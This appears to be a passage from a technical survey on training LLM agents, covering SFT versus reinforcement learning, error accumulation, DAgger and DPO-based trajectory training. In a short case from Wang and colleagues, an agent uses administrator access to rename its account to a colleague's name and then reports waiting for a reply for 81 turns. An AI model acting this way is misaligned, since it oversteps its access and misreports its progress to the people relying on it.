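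This result also shows that a model can learn good actions without imitating the reasoning behind them. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) tested the same point in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting two pillows on a sofa. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, could consult a critic when it was unsure. The critic was the same model with a different prompt, and it sometimes replaced the agent's action with a better one. Successful episodes became training data.

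The difficulty is that the agent's original reasoning may not support the corrected action. One version of the training left the reasoning out and used only the actions. In the other, the critic rewrote the reasoning to match. The researchers then tested the agents without the critic's help:

| Training | Success, original task set | Success, 140 held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 24.6% | 25.7% |
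| Actions with matching reasoning | 43.2% | 42.9% |
| Actions only | 45.7% | 43.4% |

Both versions greatly improved on the untrained agent. They differed from each other by only 2.5 points on the 134 episodes used for adaptation, which is about three episodes, and by 0.5 points on the set of 140, which is less than one. These results support Park and colleagues' conclusion that action-only training is effective without the reasoning. They don't show that reasoning in the training data does harm. The critic wrote the reasoning after choosing the action, so the results also don't show what reasoning that led to a good action would contribute.

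### Does imitation carry over to new situations?

Researchers also disagree about what happens when the task changes. Chu and colleagues took a model that had already had some SFT and compared further SFT with reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. They used the card game and V-IRL, a simulation of real city streets in which an agent follows written directions. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

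During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and the navigation agent gave its moves as compass directions. In some tests, the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the agent had to use words such as "left" and "slightly right". Other tests changed only the images, from black suits to red ones or from New York to other cities.

| Change at test time | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
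|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New direction words, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New direction words, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| New card colours | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows on direction words give accuracy per step. More SFT lowered the score in every row, and reinforcement learning raised it. The size of reinforcement learning's advantage varied widely, and with new card values it gained only three or four points. The gain also depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. In the text version of the card game, the gain was 5.99 points with ten attempts per problem and 0.48 with one.

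There are only a few new direction words, so a model that picked one at random should score above 1.3%. This suggests that the SFT model could still navigate but kept answering in compass directions.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. For Sokoban, a search algorithm provided 3,981 correct moves, all with the same instructions and the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The researchers then changed the commands, for example to numbers. In a further "fake" test, the prompt gave the new commands but the program accepted only the old ones. A model would pass this test if it kept using the old commands despite the prompt, and fail if it had lost the ability to play.

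The remedy they tried was to vary the prompts. In each training example, four random words replaced the usual commands, and the prompt explained what each one meant. They also tried demonstrations with written reasoning. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Usual commands | Unfamiliar symbols | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, moves only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
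| SFT, moves only, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 55% | 10% | 0% |

The model trained on moves alone could still solve the puzzles, but it did not follow the new commands. When the instructions are the same in every example, they don't help predict the move, so the loss doesn't train the model to use them. Varying the prompts fixed this without changing the loss. Varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles, but written reasoning did.

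Fixed prompts explain less in the card game. Under the face-card values that Chu and colleagues tested, the face cards stood for numbers that had not occurred in training, so a model had to calculate with those numbers as well as read the new rule. With varied prompts but no reasoning, the Qwen model reached only 7% and a Llama model 6%. Adding reasoning raised both to 89%, compared with 80% and 76% for reinforcement learning.

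These results are good evidence that SFT does not have to fail when the instructions change. They are weaker evidence that it can replace reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- The reasoning demonstrations came from a model that the researchers had first trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. They kept only its correct responses, so the SFT models were copying behaviour that rewards had already improved.
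- The reinforcement learning in Sokoban gave full reward for choosing the search algorithm's move, and not for eventually solving the puzzle. It therefore did not optimise long-run outcomes either.
- Reinforcement learning also went poorly with the Llama model, which solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles afterwards.
- For every method, the reported version is the one with the best average on these same tests, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

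Other researchers also look for an explanation in the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that read images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap with RL. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent controlled comparison, examines both where the examples come from and how many there are.

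Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 general reasoning benchmarks in subjects such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average benchmark score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on the general benchmarks. For SFT, solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning worked better than solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and a 70/30 mixture of the two worked best.

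But reinforcement learning had generated eight attempts at each problem, while the SFT model had been trained on only one solution to each. The researchers therefore enlarged the SFT dataset in stages. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, SFT came close to reinforcement learning on the general tests. They then added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, to match the total number of attempts, and SFT did as well as reinforcement learning. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when it used the best mixture for this larger dataset, with 90% of the examples from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

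Training on wrong answers helped even though SFT makes those answers more probable. Hou and colleagues suggest this is because many of them contain correct intermediate steps. They also found that larger datasets include more of the rare solution methods, and that models trained on these larger datasets use those methods more often on other tests. These findings depend on how accurately another language model identified the methods.

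They support this explanation with a theorem about a much simpler network, for problems that each have K correct methods. SFT generalises well to methods that make up at least 1/log K of the examples. For methods with a share of 1/K or less, it gets at most half the answers right. Reinforcement learning learns all K methods equally. The theorem does not show SFT fully catching up with reinforcement learning, because the shares add up to 1, so at most log K methods can reach the higher threshold together.

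Format affects these comparisons too. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained on single solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, far below chance. The original model scored 9.2% and the reinforcement-learning model 45.7%. The scoring program probably could not find an answer in most of the 1.1% model's replies. Part of the difference in "general reasoning" may therefore come from how the models present their answers.

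The experiment shows that a model trained with the SFT loss can generalise as well as one trained by reinforcement learning. However, the best dataset took most of its examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not offer a way to avoid it. In the tests, the model also gives one answer at a time, whereas an agent has to continue from whatever state its earlier actions produced.

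## How small errors accumulate over many steps

Suppose a repair agent learned by SFT from an expert who always edited the right file. If the agent edits the wrong file at turn 6, its state at turn 7 contains a change the expert never made, and training never covered what to do next. Its next action is more likely to be wrong, and another mistake would take it still further from the training data. This difference between the states in the training data and the states the agent reaches itself is called covariate shift.

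*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A competent expert would have looked Turner up in the directory, so expert trajectories would not show how to continue after these mistakes.

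Language models have an additional problem because their own earlier text is part of the state. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model makes more errors when its context contains its past errors, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns improved its performance, while prompting models to check themselves did not fully remove the effect. The shorter context worked because the test task needed only recent information, but a repair agent may need something it read 30 turns ago.

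Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far two student agents drifted from the expert they had learned from by SFT. The students were bug-repair agents with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted ten tasks 50 times. A separate model converted the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers compared the distributions. The distance between student and expert dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Two random samples of the expert's own trajectories stayed close together throughout. The measure captures any difference, so a student that fixes the bug by another good route also counts as distant.

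### Error-free runs and repaired runs

If an agent has a 99% chance of choosing correctly at each step, the chance of a run with no errors is 0.99^50 = 60.5% over 50 steps and 0.99^200 = 13.4% over 200. It falls below 50% at step 69.

These figures would be success rates only if every mistake were fatal. Suppose instead that an agent on the right track has a 1% chance of leaving it at each step, and that an agent off the track has a fixed chance of getting back:

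| Chance of getting back, per step | On track after 50 steps | On track after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 1% | 68.2% | 50.9% |
| 20% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

If an agent has a good chance of repairing its mistakes, the length of the task hardly matters. But it has to learn how to repair them, and demonstrations by an expert who rarely makes mistakes contain few examples.

Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original error occurred a median of 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the history contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty state. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents notice a mistake and recover.

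The simple calculation also assumes that accuracy per step stays the same in longer tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a similar model with a constant hazard, in which the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so 50% becomes 25%. Toby Ord, who proposed the model, later concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

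*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot establish that an agent's chance of failure per step falls as a task goes on. Suppose half the tasks have a constant 0.1% chance of failure per step and the other half a constant 5%. The average chance is 2.55% at the first step. Among runs that survive 50 steps, it falls to 0.47% because most runs of the harder tasks have already failed, even though the chance within each task has not changed.

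Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models on a task whose steps a program could check. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Mistakes later in the task cannot explain this. The biggest factor seemed to be that the longer task needed longer lists in its prompt. A 99% accuracy measured on short tasks may therefore be too high for long ones.

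### The quadratic bound and recoverability

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical result on accumulating errors. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and C(π) is the expected total cost of a policy over T steps. If the learner makes mistakes at a rate ε in the states that the expert visits, then

C(π) ≤ C(π_g) + T²ε,

where π_g is now the expert's policy.

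Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the agent is completely lost from then on, it pays the full cost for the remaining T − t + 1 steps, including the current one. Adding these costs over all t gives a total below both T and T²ε. With ε = 1%, the expected extra costs are:

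| Steps | Each mistake costs one step | Lost after the first mistake | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 114.3 | 200 |

Doubling the number of steps doubles the expected number of failed steps if each mistake affects only the step where it occurs. If the first mistake makes every later step fail too, going from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples that number.

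Most tasks lie somewhere in between. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe this with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This is a measure of recoverability, and a small u means that an expert can repair any single mistake cheaply. The bound becomes

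C(π) ≤ C(π_g) + uTε.

With u = 3, a 1% error rate adds at most 6 to the cost of a 200-step task. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u is as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T. An expert can usually undo a bad repository edit within a turn or two, but not a payment to the wrong account.

In this second bound, ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, whereas SFT measures errors in the expert's states. A small u therefore doesn't help an agent that hasn't learned how to recover from a mistake.

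The quadratic bound describes the worst case, and behaviour cloning can do much better. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's example, behaviour cloning copies the expert perfectly after a single trajectory. But they also prove that for any learning method, even one that can query the expert during training, there is some environment in which the expected loss is at least of order |S|T²/n, where |S| is the number of states and n the number of trajectories. Their analysis assumes that knowing the right action in one state doesn't help in any other. Language models generalise between similar states, so the result is pessimistic for them.

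### When the horizon drops out

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra reached a more favourable conclusion by analysing the log loss that SFT actually uses. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate their result. Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model trained on n expert trajectories satisfies

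J(π_g) − J(π) ≲ R_max · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The symbol ≲ leaves out a constant factor. R_max is the largest possible return, and |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent. The number of steps does not appear in the formula.

This is possible because the log losses in a trajectory add up to the negative log-probability of its full sequence of recorded actions. SFT therefore fits whole trajectories, even though it computes the loss one token at a time. With a deterministic expert, the theorem bounds the probability that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Even if every departure reduced the return to zero, the average return would fall by at most R_max times that probability, so the result doesn't require mistakes to be recoverable.

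The 99% calculation is still correct, but it keeps accuracy per step fixed as the task gets longer. For a 200-step task to have the same 60.5% of error-free runs as a 50-step task, accuracy per step has to rise from 99% to 99.75%. Each 200-step demonstration also contains four times as many decisions to learn from as a 50-step one. If the same parameters serve every step, training on these extra decisions can raise accuracy by the required amount.

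The result depends on several conditions:

- **Log loss.** Other common losses, such as squared error, can have a worse dependence on the horizon.
- **A model class that contains the expert.** Some setting of the model's parameters must reproduce the expert's policy exactly.
- **Shared parameters.** The complexity of the model class, log |Π|, must not grow with the number of steps.
- **A normalised return.** R_max must stay fixed, as it does when a repair task scores 0 or 1. If every step can earn a point, R_max grows with T.
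- **Successful training.** The optimiser must find the best fit to independently sampled expert trajectories.

The third and fourth conditions help reconcile this result with the T² scaling found by Rajaraman and colleagues. If a learner needs a separate table of actions for each step, log |Π| grows in proportion to T. If the learner can also earn a point at each step, R_max grows in proportion to T too, so the product of the two grows with T².

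With a stochastic expert, one that varies its actions, the general bound has a square root:

J(π_g) − J(π) ≲ R_max · √(log(|Π|/δ) / n),

once n is large enough. The horizon is still absent, but halving the loss now takes four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many. The staff in the cancellation example are a stochastic expert, and so is a teacher model that samples its answers.

The expert doesn't have to be optimal in either case, so the theorem promises only a return close to the expert's own.

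The formula is more useful for showing how the need for data scales than for calculating how much is needed. A model with 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each has a log |Π| of up to about 44 billion, so the formula, taken literally, would require tens of billions of trajectories. Finer measures of complexity can replace the raw count, but nobody has used them to work out a practical data requirement for language-model agents of this size.

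### Small students and noisy teachers

A small model often cannot represent the expert's policy exactly, which violates the second condition. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can then grow with the horizon again. It measures the distance between the expert's trajectories and the model's. In some cases, the best available model has a distance of at most ε², but training with log loss selects one with a distance of order ε²T, up to a fixed maximum, where T is the number of steps. If ε² is 0.001, then, ignoring constants, the trained model's distance is 0.05 for 50 steps and 0.2 for 200.

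Changing the loss can only partly reduce this problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has a worst-case factor that grows at least in proportion to T. This result covers the losses used in online imitation methods, in which the learner queries the expert during training. A different statistical method avoids the growth in theory but requires an impractical search.

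Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find another advantage of querying the expert. Their method, OVI, asks for the expert's actions along the learner's own trajectories and uses them to search for a suitable value function. The model only needs to be able to represent the expert's Q, the expected return after each action, which can be much simpler than the expert's exact choices. If two actions are equally good, the model doesn't need to reproduce how often the expert picks each. They prove that, without further assumptions, no method can get the same benefit from a fixed set of expert trajectories. In experiments on standard control tasks, OVI's advantage was greatest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. They did not test it on a language-model agent.

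Capacity cannot explain every case, because online imitation still does better than SFT when the student and teacher have exactly the same architecture. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that noise may be responsible. In their model, the teacher usually follows a good policy, but at each step it has probability η of taking an action from a noise distribution instead. The student learns only from this noisy teacher, but the aim is to match the good policy.

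A student that learns only from recorded trajectories can need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the horizon, because the chance of a noise-free trajectory shrinks with every step. If η is 0.2, only about one trajectory in 800 gets through 30 steps without noise. If the student can query the noisy teacher about the states the student itself reaches, the amount of data needed grows only with the square of the horizon, or not at all under stronger conditions. In experiments on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems, the researchers' version of online imitation did much better than SFT when the teacher was noisy and about equally well when it wasn't. The theory requires either that the noise distribution be available to the student, or that the good policy be deterministic and the noise limited.

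### DAgger: expert labels on the learner's states

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, deals with covariate shift by changing where the training states come from. The method of Ross and colleagues works as follows:

1. Train a first policy on expert trajectories.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

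If the repair agent edits the wrong file, the expert's answer might be to undo the edit. The next version of the agent then has an example of how to recover. In the early rounds, the expert can also carry out some of the actions, so that a weak policy doesn't fill the dataset with unrecoverable states.

Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly uT rounds, with unlimited data in each, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

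C(π) ≤ C(π_g) + uTε_N + a constant.

Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any one policy in the model class could achieve on the states from all N rounds. The bound grows linearly with T if mistakes are recoverable. It still allows a large loss if no single policy can match the expert in all these states, or if u is large.

In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer gives two reasons why DAgger is awkward to apply directly to language models. First, the expert supplies only one corrective action at a time, and a test suite cannot score a single action. Second, because the expert's answer differs from what the student did, the models have to reprocess long histories repeatedly.

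In 2026, Li and colleagues applied DAgger to their repair agents, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model as the teacher. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the teacher or the student acts. The teacher acts less often as training proceeds, so the trajectories become more like the student's own. Whichever model acts, the student learns to imitate the teacher's action for that turn, using the ordinary SFT loss. In a variant based on AggreVaTe, an older method, the student acts alone up to a certain turn and the teacher then completes the task.

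They compared these methods with on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the whole trajectory. The teacher doesn't write corrections but calculates how probable it finds each token that the student wrote. Training then reduces the reverse KL divergence,

D_KL(π ‖ π_g) = E_{a∼π}[ log π(a|s) − log π_g(a|s) ],

in the states that the student visits. This is the divergence from the SFT loss with the two policies swapped. The SFT version heavily penalises a student for neglecting anything the teacher does, and the reverse version penalises it for doing things the teacher rarely does. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a student with limited capacity may therefore concentrate on part of the teacher's behaviour without covering its whole range.

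In the common form of the training step, the methods differ as follows:

| Method | Who visits the states | Who supplies the actions | Weight w(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | A mixture of student and teacher | The teacher | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The student | log π_g(a\|s) − log π(a\|s) |

On the 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Li and colleagues obtained these results:

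| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe variant | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger and on-policy distillation used the same teacher, so comparing them is more informative than comparing either with GRPO, which trained on far fewer tasks. DAgger solved about 18 more tasks than on-policy distillation with the smaller model and 17 more with the larger one. Chance could move any one of these scores by about two percentage points, but the methods ranked in the same order at both sizes. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the smaller model's scores were much closer, at 15% for SFT, 16% for on-policy distillation and 17% for DAgger.

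DAgger's advantage over on-policy distillation was larger early in training. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller model solved 20% of a 100-task subset of the benchmark with DAgger and 13% with on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues attribute this to a cold start, in which a weak student working alone soon reaches states where even good advice doesn't help, whereas the teacher's turns in DAgger keep the trajectory productive. DAgger also needs only the teacher's answers, while on-policy distillation needs its token probabilities, which many commercial models don't reveal.

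The team also measured how far the smaller student diverged from the teacher in states the student itself had reached. They ran the student once on each of 100 training-collection tasks and calculated the average reverse KL divergence per token. With SFT, this fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

Covariate shift would produce this pattern, in which more training on the teacher's trajectories eventually made the student less like the teacher on the student's own trajectories. Overfitting could also produce it, because a student that had memorised its training trajectories would diverge from the teacher in any new state, including one the teacher had reached. Measuring the divergence on fresh teacher trajectories as well would distinguish the two explanations.

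### Handing over to the expert part-way

Lauffer and colleagues' own method, on-policy expert corrections, keeps more of the usual SFT procedure. The student model begins a task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the expert model takes over and continues to the end. In one example, the student fails to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then finds it, writes a patch and tests it. Because the trajectory runs to the end, a test suite can score it. The team kept only the trajectories that passed and trained the student only on the expert's turns.

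They started from a 32-billion-parameter agent that already had some SFT and solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The expert was again Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Further training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 3,000 full expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 full expert trajectories and 961 corrections | 39.0% |
| 2,000 full expert trajectories and 961 corrections | 40.0% |

The version with 1,922 trajectories outperformed the one with 3,000, so the corrections helped more than the additional expert demonstrations. A mixture of the two worked better than either alone. All three versions used only trajectories that passed the tests, so a difference in outcome filtering cannot explain the gain.

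When the team trained the model on the student's part of each trajectory as well as the expert's, the score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, almost back to where it started. Some students read the same files over and over but still happened to solve the task, so the tests did not exclude their trajectories. Leaving these repetitive trajectories in also reduced the score, to 36.4%, although they made up less than 4% of the data.

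The method covers the student's states less fully than DAgger does. The student produces only the history before the handover, and the expert determines everything after it, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply. The student also changes during training, which makes the recorded beginnings less typical of its current behaviour. Li and colleagues' AggreVaTe variant has a similar handover but collects new trajectories as the student improves. It scored lower than their turn-by-turn mixture at both model sizes.

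### The teacher remains the target

All these methods give the student better guidance in the states it reaches, but the guidance consists of the teacher's actions or probabilities. In the cancellation example, the first customer message is the same whether a person or the agent replies, so the first decision involves no covariate shift. With DAgger, the staff would say how they would respond, and their answers would split 70/30 as in the transcripts, so the average return would stay at 5.90.

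On-policy distillation can undo an improvement. Suppose the agent asks the question half the time and earns an average return of 6.50. The question gets a weight of log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51, and the discount gets a weight of log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34. Training makes the agent ask less often until it matches the staff again, which lowers its return to 5.90.

These methods could be valuable later in the conversation. If the agent offers a discount to a customer whose service is broken and gets an angry reply that appears in none of the transcripts, the staff can show it how to recover. But they would be demonstrating how they usually handle such a customer, which may not be the approach with the highest return.

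## Turning outcomes into preferences between whole trajectories

The cancellation agent needs training data that include results to learn that asking a question is better than offering a discount. Developers can supply those results through preference pairs by marking the trajectory with the higher return as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO for single replies compared by people.

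### From comparisons to a loss

The derivation starts from a standard goal in reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high return without moving too far from the reference policy π_ref, normally the SFT model:

E_{y∼π}[R(x,y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete reply and R(x,y) is its return. The positive number β sets the price of moving away. The policy with the highest value is

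π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) over every possible reply. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the cancellation example, asking the question returns 3 more than offering the discount. If the staff's habits are the reference policy and β is 1, the odds of asking rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. The best policy then asks 90% of the time and earns 7.69 on average. With β = 10, it asks only 37% of the time and earns 6.10. If the two returns were swapped, the policy with β = 1 would ask 2% of the time.

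A language model has far too many possible replies for anyone to compute Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues get around this by rearranging the formula to give the return:

R(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

They then assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that reply y_w beats reply y_l as

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

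A reply wins half the time if the returns are equal, 73% of the time if it leads by 1 and 95% if it leads by 3. Both replies answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both returns and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the models can compute. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ].

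The average is over the recorded pairs, where y_w is the preferred reply and y_l is the other. Each β log(π/π_ref) term is an implicit reward, which is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if less likely. Each update raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x) with the same weight, which is β times the probability, under the implicit rewards, that y_l is preferred to y_w. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect.

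The Bradley–Terry model allows the worse reply to win sometimes. A program that compares returns always picks the higher one, so the fitted reward then reflects how often an action wins and is no longer the return itself. Suppose action a beats action b in a share p of their pairs. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when

π(a)/π(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

In the version of the cancellation example where every conversation returns 10 or 0, the question succeeds 80% of the time and the discount 50%. If each pair has one conversation of each kind, only the question succeeds in 40% of pairs and only the discount in 10%. After dropping ties, the question wins 80% of the remaining pairs. Preference training at β = 0.1 then multiplies the odds of asking rather than offering the discount by 4¹⁰, about a million, so the agent nearly always asks. After one round of filtered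 SFT, it asked only 41% of the time.

When every trajectory either succeeds or fails, the action with the higher success rate always wins more of the untied pairs. But if the same item wins every time, p is 1 and the formula has no finite solution. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, show that DPO treats each label as if the preferred reply were infinitely better. In that case β does not stop the policy from moving away from the reference model, so developers have to rely on small learning rates and short training.

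### ETO: pairing the agent's attempts with an expert's

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, applied DPO to whole agent trajectories. Their method, Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), has five steps:

1. Train a model by SFT on expert trajectories.
2. Let it attempt each training task once.
3. Pair its trajectory with the expert's for the same task, prefer the one with the higher return and discard ties.
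4. Train on the pairs with DPO, using the model from the start of the round as the reference policy.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model.

They tested it in three text environments: WebShop, where the agent buys a product that matches a description; ScienceWorld, where it carries out simulated school experiments; and ALFWorld, the household simulation. The expert trajectories averaged 5, 14 and 10 turns respectively. WebShop and ScienceWorld give partial credit, while ALFWorld records only success or failure. The "unseen" tests change the task, for example from boiling water to boiling lead.

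The main model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023, and β was 0.1. The table gives average returns on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT, best of ten attempts | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Filtered SFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
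| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

Filtered SFT added the agent's own successes to the expert data. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an online reinforcement-learning method. Song and colleagues attribute its collapse on ALFWorld to instability. The collapse occurred in one early setup, so it is weak evidence about online training in general.

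ETO's largest gain was 12 points, on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks. A single attempt by the ETO agent did better on these tasks than the best of ten attempts by the SFT agent, so the training probably did more than make the SFT agent's occasional successes more frequent. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B improved on the same test by 11.0 and 10.3 points.

The size of the gain is less certain. When another team reran both methods with Llama-2-7B, ETO beat SFT by 5 points on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks (61.1 to 56.0), and a 2026 rerun discussed under "What the preference label measures" found high variance. The preferred trajectory is usually the expert's, so outcomes mainly decide which tasks produce a pair. The expert's and agent's trajectories also differ in other ways, such as the wording of their reasoning, and DPO reinforces those differences too.

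Repeating the process soon stopped helping. Scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds and declined after the third. On ALFWorld only the first round helped, and the next two left the agent below its SFT score. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, since every round reuses the same tasks and expert trajectories.

ETO also depended on a competent starting model. In an experiment without expert data, the untuned Llama model scored 17.9 on WebShop. Preference training on pairs of its own attempts reduced the score to 12.5, while SFT on its successful attempts raised it to 48.4. Preference training after that SFT raised it further to 51.2.

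### Many turns, many normalisers

A trajectory differs from a single reply because the environment writes part of it. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's observations. The observation probabilities are the same under π and π_ref, so they cancel, and the multi-turn version of the loss replaces each reply's log-ratio with a sum over the agent's turns:

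Σ_t log[π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)].

In practice, developers leave the observation tokens out of the loss, as they do in SFT.

The normaliser is harder to remove. Each state has its own Z(s), and two trajectories for the same task share only the first state with certainty. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work out what is left over. Let V(s) = β log Z(s), which is the expected future return from state s under the best policy, minus the future KL penalty. Then

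R(τ) = β Σ_t log[π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + V(s_1) + Σ_t ( V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})] ).

V(s_1) is the same for both trajectories and cancels. The last sum measures luck, since each term compares the value of the state the agent reached with the average value over the observations it might have received. If the environment always responds to the same history in the same way, this sum is zero and the multi-turn DPO loss is exact. Running a calculation or reading a file meets this condition, but a conversation with a customer does not, because the customer may answer the same question in different ways.

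Xiong and colleagues trained models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code, a setting where the condition holds. Repeated rounds of training on preferences based only on the final answer raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 46.1% to 51.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.5% to 83.9% on the easier GSM8K.

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that always returns 5 and a gamble that returns 6 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The gamble returns 3.6 on average. Winning takes the agent to a state worth 2.4 more than this average, and losing takes it to one worth 3.6 less. These differences are luck, and subtracting them from the return leaves 3.6 in both cases. The ordinary training loss does not subtract them, so after a win it credits the gamble with 6, more than the safe action's 5.

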